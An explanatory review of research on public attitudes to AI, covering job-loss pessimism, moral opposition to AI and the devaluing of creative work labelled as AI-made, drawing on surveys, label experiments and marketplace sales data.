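The effect of a single message also doesn't seem to last. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no differences between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, they could have missed an effect of three or four points, but they would probably have detected one as large as the original 6.7. Hearing the same message every week might have a longer-lasting effect.

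Concern for society may also be less intense than the polls suggest. About 43% of participants said they would sign one of three online petitions about AI, but only around 3% did. Of those who signed, 36% chose the pessimistic petition, 12% chose the optimistic one, and the rest chose the balanced one.

### Is the pessimism really about AI?

People who are gloomy about work in general are also gloomier about AI. The Economic Innovation Group found that workers were 18 to 26 points more likely to call AI a threat to jobs, and 9 to 15 points more likely to call it a threat to their own career, if they thought America no longer valued hard work, thought good jobs were hard to find, or were dissatisfied with their career.

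The group built a statistical model of AI anxiety to compare pessimism with other influences, and measured how much each variable improved the model. A variable's measured contribution depends on when it is added, because a later variable may repeat information already in the model. The group therefore averaged each variable's contribution over every possible order, a method called Shapley decomposition. Beliefs accounted for 45% to 47% of the model's explanatory power, AI use for 37% to 38%, and characteristics such as income, age, type of work and party for 16% to 17%.

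These are shares of what the model explains, which may be a small part of the differences between people. If the model explained 20% of the variation in AI anxiety, beliefs would account for about 9% of the total.

The analysis also doesn't show that personal circumstances matter little. The model didn't include whether AI could do a worker's job or had already harmed her. It also counts career dissatisfaction as a belief, although a worker in a bad job may be describing her situation. And anxiety about AI could be causing some of the pessimism, since someone may say good jobs are hard to find because she expects AI to destroy them.

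Economic Innovation Group's results on income also show how much the wording matters. In its survey, workers earning under $50,000 were more likely than others to see AI as a threat to their own career, whereas in the British survey graduates were more worried than non-graduates. The group asked people to choose whether AI was a threat, an opportunity or neither, so a well-paid programmer who both fears AI and profits from it might choose "opportunity" there but say she is worried in the British survey.

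### Telling people about the risk

People may oppose AI less than their own interests would justify because they underestimate the danger. If so, informing them about the danger should increase opposition. Early experiments found little sign of this. Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) describes three by the political scientist Baobao Zhang. Information about automation changed what people believed about the threat to jobs, but it didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) adds that people still opposed trade and immigration after seeing evidence that automation was by far the bigger risk to jobs.

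Zhang and Anil Menon later tested a more alarming message by showing people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but had little effect on when they expected job losses or how much they supported government responses such as retraining.

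An average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions. When Arntz and colleagues gave people scientific findings about automation, the findings reduced their concerns on average but shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed beforehand.

The choice of policy also matters, because someone who wants to stop AI may have no particular interest in retraining or unemployment benefits, which help people live with a new technology. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,100 members of Spain's workforce in late 2018 about both this kind of policy and policies to restrict new technology. Before stating their preferences, a random third of participants answered questions about how new technology might affect their own job prospects. These questions mentioned gains as well as losses and gave no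 figures for anyone's risk. Other participants answered questions about trade or the environment, or went straight to the policies.

Thinking about technology made pessimists more supportive of slowing its adoption at work. It didn't make them want more spending on unemployment benefits or social services, and it had no visible effect on optimists. Only people in the technology group had said whether they were pessimistic, so the researchers used their answers to train a model that predicted everyone's outlook from characteristics such as age, income and political ideology.

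This is some of the better evidence for the self-interest explanation, because the pessimism concerned people's own jobs. Workers whose tasks were easier to automate were more pessimistic, though only moderately. But the people identified by the model may be pessimistic about most things. The group that wanted to slow technology was also tiny. Among people who answered none of the preliminary questions, fewer than 5% wanted slower adoption and 66% wanted faster adoption. Spaniards in 2018 were thinking about robots and office software, and opinion of AI has been much less favourable since then.

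Workers who watch AI do their own job seem to show a similar pattern. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh found that telling American workers the probability of job loss in their occupation changed the levels of taxation and government handouts they preferred. *Beliefs about Bots* describes this as an increase in support for redistribution. A specific probability may make people think harder about lost income than a general question about technology does, and Americans may feel less protected by existing benefits than Spaniards do.

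A worker could prefer slowing AI down to receiving compensation purely out of self-interest, so that preference doesn't necessarily reflect principle. Jacobs asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to quit their jobs. A majority would quit only if offered at least 80% of their salary, and a fifth would refuse even 120%. Unemployment benefits usually pay much less than 80%, and they don't replace the companionship or sense of purpose that many people get from work.

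Support for social spending doesn't reliably indicate personal fear. In Haslberger and colleagues' ChatGPT experiment, support rose without any rise in fear.

### Separating the two motives

Researchers could separate fear for oneself from concern for others by varying what participants are told about each risk in the same experiment. They would tell a random half of the participants that AI poses a high risk to their own occupation, and tell the rest that the risk is low. They would independently vary what they said about everyone else's jobs. They could do this honestly by choosing at random which published estimate to show, because estimates for the same occupation differ widely.

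The results might look like this, using invented figures for the share of people who oppose AI:

| | Low risk to other people's jobs | High risk to other people's jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk to own job | 40% | 52% |
| High risk to own job | 48% | 60% |

In this study, a high risk to other people raises opposition by 12 points, regardless of what participants have heard about their own jobs. A high personal risk raises it by 8 points.

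The researchers would also need to check what participants concluded from the messages. A bookkeeper who learns that AI threatens lawyers may start to fear for her own job. Battiston and colleagues did check this, which is why their experiment is good evidence of sociotropic concern, but they didn't vary what people heard about their own risk. The video experiment did vary this, but a worker who watches AI do her job also sees what it could do to her colleagues, so the videos may have increased her concern for them too.

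In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) argue that self-interest and concern for others probably both shape attitudes to regulating AI. In their experiment, people received information about how technology will affect workers in particular kinds of job. Comparing participants who do that kind of work with those who don't can help to separate the two motives. But people aren't randomly assigned to jobs, so the two groups may react differently for other reasons.

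Newer experiments concentrate on people's own jobs. In *AI Survey France*, a study registered by Aghion et al. (2026), randomly chosen workers receive an infographic about how AI could automate, assist or simplify their occupation. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a 2026 conference paper, describes an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about the risk that their own jobs will be automated. If such information changes opinions of AI, the researchers will still need to know whether it also changed what people expect to happen to everyone else.

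## Would some people oppose AI even if it did no harm?

In surveys of representative samples of Americans, most people who opposed a particular use of AI said that proof of its benefits wouldn't change their minds. Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and four colleagues, who report this in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that resistance to AI is partly moral. Fear of job losses, whether one's own or other people's, is a worry about harm, so it should ease if AI turned out to be harmless.

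Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI outright, depending on how it was used. Most of that range is below the 39% to 57% who judge AI negatively in national polls, probably because people can worry about AI in general without objecting to a neighbour using a chatbot.

A bare majority of opponents is about 22% of the public when 44% oppose a use, and about 3% when 6% do. Moral opponents of any one use are therefore a minority of the public, as Inzlicht stresses in an introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). For some uses, they may not be a majority even among opponents. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covered four uses, and most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for only three of them: AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI.

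The researchers also analysed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Moral language was about as common in headlines on AI as in those on vaccines and genetically modified food. According to another version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Public concern in Pew's surveys also jumped after ChatGPT's release.

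But a headline accusing a chatbot of endangering children uses moral language about harm, so counting moral language can't show that the moral objection is separate from the harm. The count also measures what editors publish rather than what readers think.

### Three tests of moral conviction

The surveys used three tests that psychologists had already applied to genetically modified food. Yoel Inbar, one of the researchers on the AI study, also worked on the food research. In Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, people first agreed or disagreed with "I do not oppose this", where "this" meant genetically engineering plants and animals. They then responded to a statement for each test:

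- Insensitivity to consequences: it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".
- Insensitivity to quantity: allowing some of it is "equally wrong" as allowing "twice as much", because "The amount doesn't matter".
- Universalism: it would be "wrong even in a country where everyone thought it was not wrong".

Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 515 opposed genetic engineering. The researchers called 366 of those opponents (71%) absolutists because they agreed with the first statement. Another 56 people contradicted themselves by agreeing both that they didn't oppose the practice and that it should be banned. Which statement was used as the test made little difference, since 80% of participants gave the same answer to all three.

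Universalism shows that an objection is moral, but not that it is unrelated to harm. Most people would say that poisoning a river is wrong even in a country where everyone approves of it, and their reason is the damage it does. The quantity test is more useful, because someone who cares about harm should think twice as much harm is worse. But people often fail to adjust their concern to the size of a harm that does bother them.

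Only the first statement is directly about risks and benefits, and agreeing with it may not mean that someone would object even if there were no harm. In the same survey, Scott and colleagues also asked about fishing in a way that kills dolphins. Among people who opposed this, 77% were absolutists, slightly more than among opponents of genetic engineering. They presumably objected because dolphins die. People can therefore refuse to accept any benefit as a justification because they consider the harm so serious.

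Some people may also agree with the statement just to express strong disapproval. In later surveys by Inbar and colleagues, 93.1% of French opponents of genetically engineered food and 87.4% of German ones counted as insensitive to consequences. A test that nearly every opponent passes does little to separate those with fixed principles from those who would reconsider.

### What it means that one factor fits

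People who oppose one use of AI tend to oppose others. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that a single latent factor best explained attitudes to the different uses. A latent factor is a variable that researchers can't observe directly but infer from patterns in people's answers. For example, pupils who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry and physics, so we might infer that a general ability affects all three.

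In this model, each person has one hidden score for hostility to AI, and

attitude to a use = (weight × hidden score) + whatever is particular to that use.

The weight shows how closely attitudes to a given use follow the hidden general score. If attitudes to AI art and to legal AI each correlate at 0.7 with that score, they should correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, with each other. The model fits well if one score per person can reproduce the correlations between attitudes to all the uses.

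With a single factor, people can still find some uses of AI more objectionable than others. Far more people may oppose AI companions than chatbots, even if the people most hostile to one are also the most hostile to the other.

In the early version, the researchers took this result as support for the idea that moral attitudes come first and shape later rationalisations about AI's effects. But the model only shows that attitudes go together. The hidden score could equally reflect distrust of technology companies, or a belief that AI does widespread harm. A person who thinks every AI product wastes electricity and puts people out of work will object to both art generators and legal software. Correlations between answers also can't show whether the moral attitude or the belief about harm came first.

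### Excuses or reasons?

The people who moralised AI most strongly usually gave practical reasons for opposing it. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues take this as a sign that practical arguments alone won't persuade these people. If someone objects that chatbots make mistakes, then objects to their electricity use when she learns that they have become more accurate, the mistakes probably weren't why she opposed AI.

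But people also talk about practical harms when those harms are what bother them. Someone with several reasons for opposing AI can still oppose it after losing one, just as a person who dislikes a flat for its rent, noise and damp might still turn it down after a rent cut. To show that the reasons are excuses, researchers would have to remove all of them and find that the opposition remained.

The researchers have stronger evidence from behaviour. They invited participants from two of the surveys back 75 or 573 days later for a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less. If a typical participant used it ten times, someone who moralised AI more than about 84% of the others did would have used it about six times.

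This is more convincing than a survey answer, because participants gave up a benefit to avoid AI, and their moralisation scores were recorded before they did so. But the benefit was to themselves, so they could still have refused AI because they thought it harmed others, just as a shopper might refuse cheap clothes because of conditions in the factory. People with high moralisation scores may also have had less practice with AI or expected it to grade badly.

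### Why people might reject a harmless AI

In *No Absolutism Here*, the psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein argue that people can't properly consider a hypothetical they find unbelievable. They use child prostitution as an example. Almost everyone would ban it no matter how great the benefits, but they can't imagine a world in which it is beneficial, and they oppose it precisely because it harms children. Gray and Schein say the food survey's supplementary data showed that opponents rejected the idea that genetically modified food could be beneficial.

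The same problem could affect questions about AI. A translator who has watched her colleagues lose work may read "even if AI proved beneficial" but still answer about the AI she knows.

Other respondents may understand the hypothetical but distrust whoever would have to prove that AI is safe and beneficial. They may expect that proof to come from the companies selling it. A person who has heard a company promise safety and then seen its product fail has good reason to ignore the next promise. She might still accept AI if a source she trusted vouched for it.

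Researchers could test this by randomly varying who vouches for the AI. If opposition fell much more when an independent safety agency vouched for it than when the developer did, distrust would explain part of the apparent moral conviction. Some people who say they won't compromise on AI may also bargain when given a specific offer, just as many people who don't support a local data centre would accept one for a large enough rebate.

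Moral conviction may also begin with harm and outlast it. Suppose an illustrator loses clients to image generators and comes to believe that machines shouldn't make art. Two years later she earns more than before, but she still believes it. A survey would correctly record that her opposition no longer depends on the harm, even though the harm caused it. An artist whose work a company used without permission may likewise feel that later benefits don't make up for it.

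If losses from AI create lasting convictions against it, counting only the people currently suffering harm underestimates how much opposition comes from harm, and fixing the harm won't necessarily win opponents back.

### The theory that moral judgement rests on perceived harm

Gray and Schein's objection comes from a broader theory called dyadic morality, which holds that people judge an act to be wrong when they perceive someone causing harm and someone else suffering it. These perceptions are quick and intuitive, and they needn't be accurate. Gray and Schein give the example of abortion, on which people reach opposite moral judgements because some see the removal of cells without a mind and others see the murder of a baby.

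The rival view is that people can judge an act wrong because of a feeling, such as disgust, even if it harms no one. Scott and colleagues cite experiments in which people continued to condemn sex between siblings and a family eating its dead dog after researchers explicitly ruled out harmful consequences. Gray and Schein reply that people automatically perceive harm even in scenarios designed to be harmless.

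A reanalysis of the food survey tested the two views. Among the supposed absolutists, perceived risk was strongly related to support for restrictions on genetically modified food (a coefficient of 0.56, where 0 would mean no relationship). The relationship was somewhat weaker among opponents who weren't absolutists (0.41), whereas it should have been stronger among them if absolutists really ignored consequences. The coefficient for disgust among the absolutists was 0.08, which could be due to chance.

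This is good evidence that people who call themselves absolutists still think about harm, but it doesn't show that thinking about harm caused their opposition. Scott and colleagues had already pointed out that people's attitude to a technology may shape their beliefs about its risks. Someone repelled by modified food may conclude that it must be dangerous and want it restricted. Gray and Schein acknowledge that correlation doesn't imply causation, but they cite other experiments in which changing how harmful an act seemed changed how strongly people condemned it.

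Explaining opposition better than disgust does is also fairly weak support for the harm theory, because disgust isn't the only alternative. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, found that absolutist opposition to genetically modified food was more closely tied to fear than to disgust, specifically a tendency to feel creeped out by strange and subtly abnormal events. Being creeped out falls somewhere between the harm and disgust accounts, because it is a response to possible danger, but a person who finds an AI companion creepy may be unable to name anyone it would hurt. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* defends a simpler explanation, that people oppose such food because they think it is unsafe and of doubtful value.

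Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) presented some evidence on the other side in a talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*. They reported that opposition to genetically engineered food responds specifically to arguments that answer moral objections. If people opposed it only because they thought it dangerous, reassurance about safety should work at least as well. However, an argument that genetic engineering resembles natural processes could make the food seem safer as well as less immoral.

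If researchers count damage to tradition, dignity or the soul as perceived harm, almost any moral objection will fit the harm theory, and no survey could refute it.

Even if Gray and Schein are right, that wouldn't show that people oppose AI out of self-interest, because the harm people perceive may fall entirely on others.

### Which uses of AI people find unacceptable

Perceived risk is one of several features that predict how people judge a particular use of AI. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI, half of them personal and half organisational. Each person saw 12. For each one, they ticked whether it was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural, or reduced accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

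Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant and treating it politely. To test whether the five qualities could predict these averages, the researchers left out one use at a time and predicted its rating from the other 99. The predictions explained 91.4% of the variation between uses, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone.

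The table shows how much the average rating changes when ten more people in every 100 think a quality applies and the figures for the other four qualities stay the same. It excludes the 20 items about how people treat AI systems.

| Quality | Personal uses | Organisational uses |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Creates benefit | +0.27 | +0.11 (could be chance) |
| Dishonest | −0.12 | −0.23 |
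| Unnatural | −0.16 | −0.26 |
| Reduces accountability | −0.01 (could be chance) | −0.10 |

Suppose two personal uses of AI seem equally risky, beneficial and honest, but 10% of people consider the first unnatural and 90% consider the second unnatural. The second would score about 1.3 points lower on the seven-point scale. This is some of the best evidence that people object to AI for reasons besides the risks they perceive.

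It doesn't show that they object to harmless things. Dishonesty harms the person who is fooled, and reduced accountability can leave a victim with nobody to blame. A use of AI can also be harmful without being risky in the ordinary sense. If a company says it will replace its illustrators with AI, their losses are certain, so a participant might not tick "risky". Unnaturalness is the hardest of the five to describe as harm, but people may call something unnatural partly because they sense a danger they can't name.

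Participants might also have ticked bad qualities for a use because they already disapproved of it. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the average views of people who found a use acceptable and people who found it unacceptable, so that a use wouldn't look riskier just because more people disliked it. The five qualities then explained 46.6% of the variation, about half as much as before but still a large share.

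The two groups agreed fairly well about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but much less about which were beneficial (0.20). This resembles the Annenberg finding that frequent users and non-users of AI differ more over its benefits than its harms. Some people who seem to have a moral objection to AI may actually doubt that it does anyone much good.

These results and the single factor in the moralisation study can both be right, because the results concern why people accept some uses and reject others, while the factor concerns why some people are more hostile than others. A person who scores high on that factor may rate every use two points lower than her neighbour, and both may still rank nuclear weapons last. Differences between uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, so even a perfect model of which uses people dislike would leave most of it unexplained.

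### How to separate moral conviction from perceived harm

Researchers could test whether harm creates moral conviction by following people before and after AI harms them. They could give the three tests to several thousand illustrators and translators, then use payment records to see who lost work over the next two years. If harm creates conviction, people who lost work should become more absolutist than similar people who didn't. If conviction comes first, losing work should make little difference to it, but people who began as absolutists should be quicker to blame AI than others whose income fell by the same amount.

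Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues' follow-up has part of this design, because they measured moralisation first and contacted the same people up to 573 days later. But they then measured how much those people used AI, not whether AI had harmed them. The follow-up shows that moral attitudes predict later AI use, but not where those attitudes came from.

Some moral views of AI change with information. A researcher writing in Scientific American reports that the more people learn about the datasets, training and prompting behind AI art, the less comfortable they are with its morality. People who knew nothing about the training data can't already have objected to it on principle. Reassuring information may not change views as much, since people may form a moral objection more easily than they give one up.

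An experiment could directly test whether reassurance reduces opposition. Researchers would give a random half of AI art's opponents evidence about a real image generator whose makers had paid every artist, used little electricity and replaced nobody. They would then ask whether participants believed the evidence and whether they still objected. In an invented example, 70 out of 100 opponents first say that no benefit could change their minds. After seeing the evidence, 40 of the 100 believe that this generator is harmless, and 10 of those 40 still oppose it. The share who object among those who believe the evidence is then 25%, far below the original 70%.

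The 25% could be too low for opponents in general, because the people most willing to believe the evidence may already have been the least hostile. The other 60 would still be judging an AI they considered harmful, so their answers couldn't show what they would think of a harmless one.

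## Why do people value work less when told AI made it?

On average, people rate the same story, picture or song lower if they believe AI made it. It is less clear whether they also pay less for it. If buyers avoid AI products to protect the workers AI replaces, the lower ratings would be a sign of sociotropic concern. But experiments so far have found little evidence of that motive, and the sense that AI work is inauthentic seems to matter more.

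### The same story with two labels

In a label experiment, participants all read, see or hear the same item, but researchers randomly tell some that a person made it and others that an AI did. Comparing stories written by AI with stories written by people wouldn't isolate the label's effect, because one set might be better written.

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 such experiments on creative writing with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Learning that AI was involved lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. That would lower a story's score from 5.0 to about 4.7.

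The penalty for labeling work as AI-made is small but hard to remove. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers could not reliably reduce it by switching between poetry and prose, replacing human characters with aliens and robots, giving the AI a name and a gender, or having people first read about AI's impressive abilities.

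In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) gave 556 people passages with no label, a true label or a false one. They found a 13.7-point bias towards text labelled as human. The false labels marked human writing as AI and AI writing as human, so the quality of AI's writing can't explain the bias.

People can also prefer AI work until they learn that AI made it. In *When Music is Made by AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) studied 1,248 German-speaking listeners of pop and electronic dance music. They varied whether a song was human-made or AI-generated and whether listeners were told. Listeners who weren't told slightly preferred the AI songs and were willing to pay as much for them as for human ones. Telling listeners that a song was AI-generated lowered both their appreciation of it and the amount they would pay.

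The three researchers write in ProMarket that pop listeners accounted for most of this effect. In their smaller study of 425 people, which used only electronic dance music, disclosure didn't lower ratings. Fans of a genre built on synthesisers may find AI less out of place, though the experiments didn't test that explanation.

Other music studies have also found conflicting effects of AI labels. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes research by Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes in which an AI label made listeners less likely to imagine a story as they listened, even if a human had composed the music. But PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias in new pop music* describes a study from Singapore in which listeners reported more happiness, interest and awe when pop songs were labeled as AI-made than when they were labeled as human-made.

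### Do people pay less as well?

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay extra for human work. This is a stated preference, which people can express without paying anything. To measure revealed preference, researchers have to make people give up money or time.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown. They gave it to 654 people, told half of them that ChatGPT had written it, and let the rest believe that Brown had. Partway through the story, they asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend typing out text to read it.

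The researchers then drew a price at random. A reader whose limit was at least that high paid the random price and read the ending. This gives people a reason to answer honestly, because if they state too low a limit they may miss an ending they wanted, and if they state too high a limit they may have to pay more than it is worth to them.

Readers rated the AI-labelled story 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest drops for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But the two groups' limits differed by only 0.2 cents (the average was about 18 cents) and 0.04 minutes of work. The groups also spent about the same time reading.

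Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing than for AI writing. These people rated the story half a standard deviation lower when it was labelled as AI-written, yet they offered about as much money and time for it as for the human-labelled version.

It would be easy to conclude that people don't mean what they say about AI, but the experiment can't quite show that. Among all readers, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher. If lower ratings reduce offers at the same rate, the label should have cost the story

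0.28 × 4.8 = 1.3 cents.

The reported results imply a margin of error of about two cents, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop that small, but it does rule out a large discount. Readers also made their offers halfway through the story, when they may have been curious about the ending, whereas someone who sees an AI label in a bookshop might never start reading.

Auctions can test this with objects that people take home. In *Valuing AI Art*, Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) planned laboratory auctions of human and AI pictures that viewers couldn't tell apart. They titled the resulting paper *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*.

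Their later working paper with Timo Heinrich, which Hamburg University of Technology announced as *A Silver Lining?* (2026), compares human-made and AI-generated production in two domains. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), the team's plan for a new set of auctions, covers art prints and mugs printed with haiku. Each participant will have £12 and bid on ten items, knowing either that AI made them all or that humans did. The computer will group bidders in fours and pick one round to count. The highest bidder in that round will get the item but pay only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than an item is worth to them.

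The team predicted lower bids for AI prints and AI mugs. They planned for 252 people per group, which would give them a good chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, or about 58p judging by the spread of bids in the first experiment. Even these auctions could therefore fail to detect a drop of 20p or 30p in bids for the AI items.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a small market in computer games. Participants designed some games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others without human input. Buyers offered up to a dollar to play each game for at least a minute instead of a plain version. In the first of three studies, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the participants' games.

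Telling buyers whether a human or an AI had designed each game had almost no effect on how much more they valued the AI's games. Across the studies, the AI's games were worth 6.8 cents more than the human ones to buyers who weren't told, and 6.0 cents more to buyers who were. Buyers who weren't told couldn't work out which games were the AI's. They put the chance of a human designer at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human ones.

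The studies could have missed a preference for human games for two reasons. First, the figures imply a margin of error of about six cents on the effect of the label, which is wide enough to hide a modest preference. Second, every "human" game also involved AI, because the designers used a coding agent. In the writing experiments, readers judged a story as harshly when a person had used AI as a tool as when AI had written it alone. If game buyers felt the same way, both labels would have put them off equally, and the comparison would show no effect.

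### What sells on real marketplaces

On CGTrader, an online marketplace for the 3D models that architects and game designers use, AI-generated models make up one in six uploads but only 2.6% of sales and about 1.1% of revenue. *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports these figures from a company study of sales between June 2025 and May 2026. They imply that AI models sold for less than half the price of human-made ones, on average.

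AI-made models were a smaller share of what buyers could choose from than of new uploads, because the site has more than two million models and had accepted AI-made ones for only about a year. If they were one in six new uploads but one in 30 of all models for sale, we would expect them to make up about 3.3% of sales, not far above their actual share.

Lower quality is the other likely explanation. Rogelberg reports that 20% of CGTrader's customers had tried an AI model and found it inadequate, while 5% had tried one that worked well. The company's chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, said that customers don't hate AI but want high quality, which human designers still provide more often.

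The same difficulty affects evidence on books and apps. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI writing, and that people used those books less than other books. Most of this gap was due to differences in who wrote the books, and the gap has been shrinking. The researchers used AI detection to identify the books, so many readers may not have known that AI was involved.

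Dennis Zhang, a professor at Washington University in St. Louis, found that AI coding agents greatly increased the number of new smartphone apps, while the number with more than ten reviews fell. He told Rogelberg that inexperienced developers may be making worse apps, or that customers may be looking for a human touch, but his results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Buyers don't always avoid work they know AI made. According to Stanford GSB, a large image marketplace began accepting AI pictures in December 2022 and required sellers to label them. The school's researchers studied 3.2 million images from 62,000 artists and producers. Rogelberg reports that consumers on the marketplace gravitated towards the AI images. Scientific American reports that in early 2025, buyers at Christie's paid more than $700,000 for a collection of AI art, above the auction house's estimates, although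 more than 6,000 artists had protested.

AI seems to do less well in music streaming. Deezer has received at least 75,000 AI tracks a day, but after it removes fraudulent streams, the remaining listening is limited and concentrated on a few viral tracks, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Cylon Problem and Informational Power*. The institute treats this as evidence that listeners dislike AI music. However, most new songs by unknown human musicians also attract few listeners, so AI tracks should be compared with those rather than with all human music.

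### Do people favour humans or reject AI?

People may rate work labeled as AI-made lower than work labeled as human-made because they mark AI's work down, mark human work up, or both. Researchers need a third group that sees no label to distinguish these possibilities.

In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (2023), Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline compared marketing copy and campaign messages by professional writers, by GPT-4, and by the two working together. As Walsh explains in *Study gauges how people perceive AI-created content*, people who didn't know the source preferred the AI's work. Learning the source raised ratings of anything a human had helped to make, but didn't change ratings of work the AI had done alone. Zhang and Gosline concluded that people favour humans but aren't averse to AI.

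In the music experiments by Friedrichsen and colleagues, songs lost appeal once listeners knew AI had made them, which suggests that people value AI work less. *Struggle Premium*, however, cites research on art by Bellaiche and others as evidence that people value human work more rather than AI work less. The 16 writing experiments can't show which explanation is right, since they mainly compared an AI label with a human one.

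Part of the disagreement may come from what people assume when there is no label. Suppose they would give a picture 70 points if they thought a human made it and 60 if they thought AI did. If a share *p* of viewers assume that unlabelled pictures are human-made, the average unlabelled rating is 60 + 10*p*. The same 10-point preference for human work can then look like either favouritism or rejection:

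| Viewers who assume an unlabelled picture is human-made | Gain from a human label | Loss from an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 point | 9 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 9 points | 1 point |

In 2022, most people probably assumed that a song on the radio had a human composer, so labeling it as human-made would have added no information. That assumption is weakening. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed British adults a news article with a real press photograph, and 47% of those who saw no photo credit said the picture was AI-generated. As more people suspect that unlabeled work is AI-made, a human label will raise ratings more and an AI label will lower them less, even if people's tastes stay the same.

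This can't fully explain Zhang and Gosline's result. An AI label would make no difference only if nearly everyone already assumed that the unlabelled copy was AI-made, which seems unlikely in 2023. People may really favour human work in marketing, where they don't expect much self-expression, while rejecting AI in songs and stories. But later studies don't support the general claim that people have no aversion to AI.

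### Effort, authenticity or expected quality?

If people value AI work less because they expect it to be bad, good experiences with it should reduce the penalty. Some evidence supports this. *Liking Without Endorsing* reports that people expected less of AI music, but that who made it mattered less to their judgements of quality once they had listened. In Conlon and Schwardmann's market, professional game designers predicted that buyers would offer 17 cents less for the AI's game than for their own, but expected the AI to win as soon as they had read its idea.

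Low expectations can't fully explain the penalty on writing. Readers in the label experiments could read the text themselves, and reading about AI's abilities beforehand didn't reliably reduce the penalty. But expectations can change how people experience something. Abel and Johnson found that readers who saw the AI label were 6.6 points less likely to remember a detail of the story, so they may have read it less attentively.

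Believing that AI was involved may also lower people's opinion of the company that used it. In the news experiment, replacing the photograph with an AI image, labelled or not, hardly changed how many of the 2,870 participants signed up for the publisher's newsletter. Yet sign-ups were about 10 percentage points lower among people who thought the image was AI-generated, even when it was a real photograph, and they also rated the publisher as lower in quality. Adena and colleagues say that beliefs drove this behaviour, but only the images were randomly assigned. People who already distrust a publisher may be quicker to suspect its photographs and less likely to want its newsletter.

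People may also value AI's work less because it takes less effort, since a novel takes a writer years and a chatbot minutes. If this were the reason, readers should give some credit to a person who wrote with AI's help. The writing experiments found that they didn't, although readers may assume that anyone using AI did very little. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023) also found that people rated art lower when AI had only assisted a human, but that they gave the artist more credit after first considering art made by AI alone.

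Buyers in the first study's games market had just designed games themselves and knew how much work it took, but they also offered no significant premium for games that other people had designed.

Authenticity has more support as an explanation. According to Dolan, Raj and his colleagues measured several possible reasons for the lower ratings, including perceived effort and emotional depth, and authenticity explained the ratings best. *The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity* (Dillion, Hester and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies in which art seemed more authentic when it appeared to reveal its creator's experiences, feelings and intentions. This would explain why people value AI art less even when it is technically good. It also fits a 2022 experiment, cited by Zhang and Gosline, in which people disliked receiving a consoling email from someone who had used AI to write it. The recipient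 wants to know that a friend cares, and well-chosen words from a machine don't show that.

However, someone who enjoys a story less for another reason may then call it inauthentic. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people guessed whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to think a human had made a picture if it was their favourite, and the link was similar for AI-made and human-made favourites. Some may have liked the picture because they thought a human made it, while others may have found it so moving that they concluded a human must have made it. If enjoyment affects beliefs about who made a work, it could also affect ratings of how authentic the work is.

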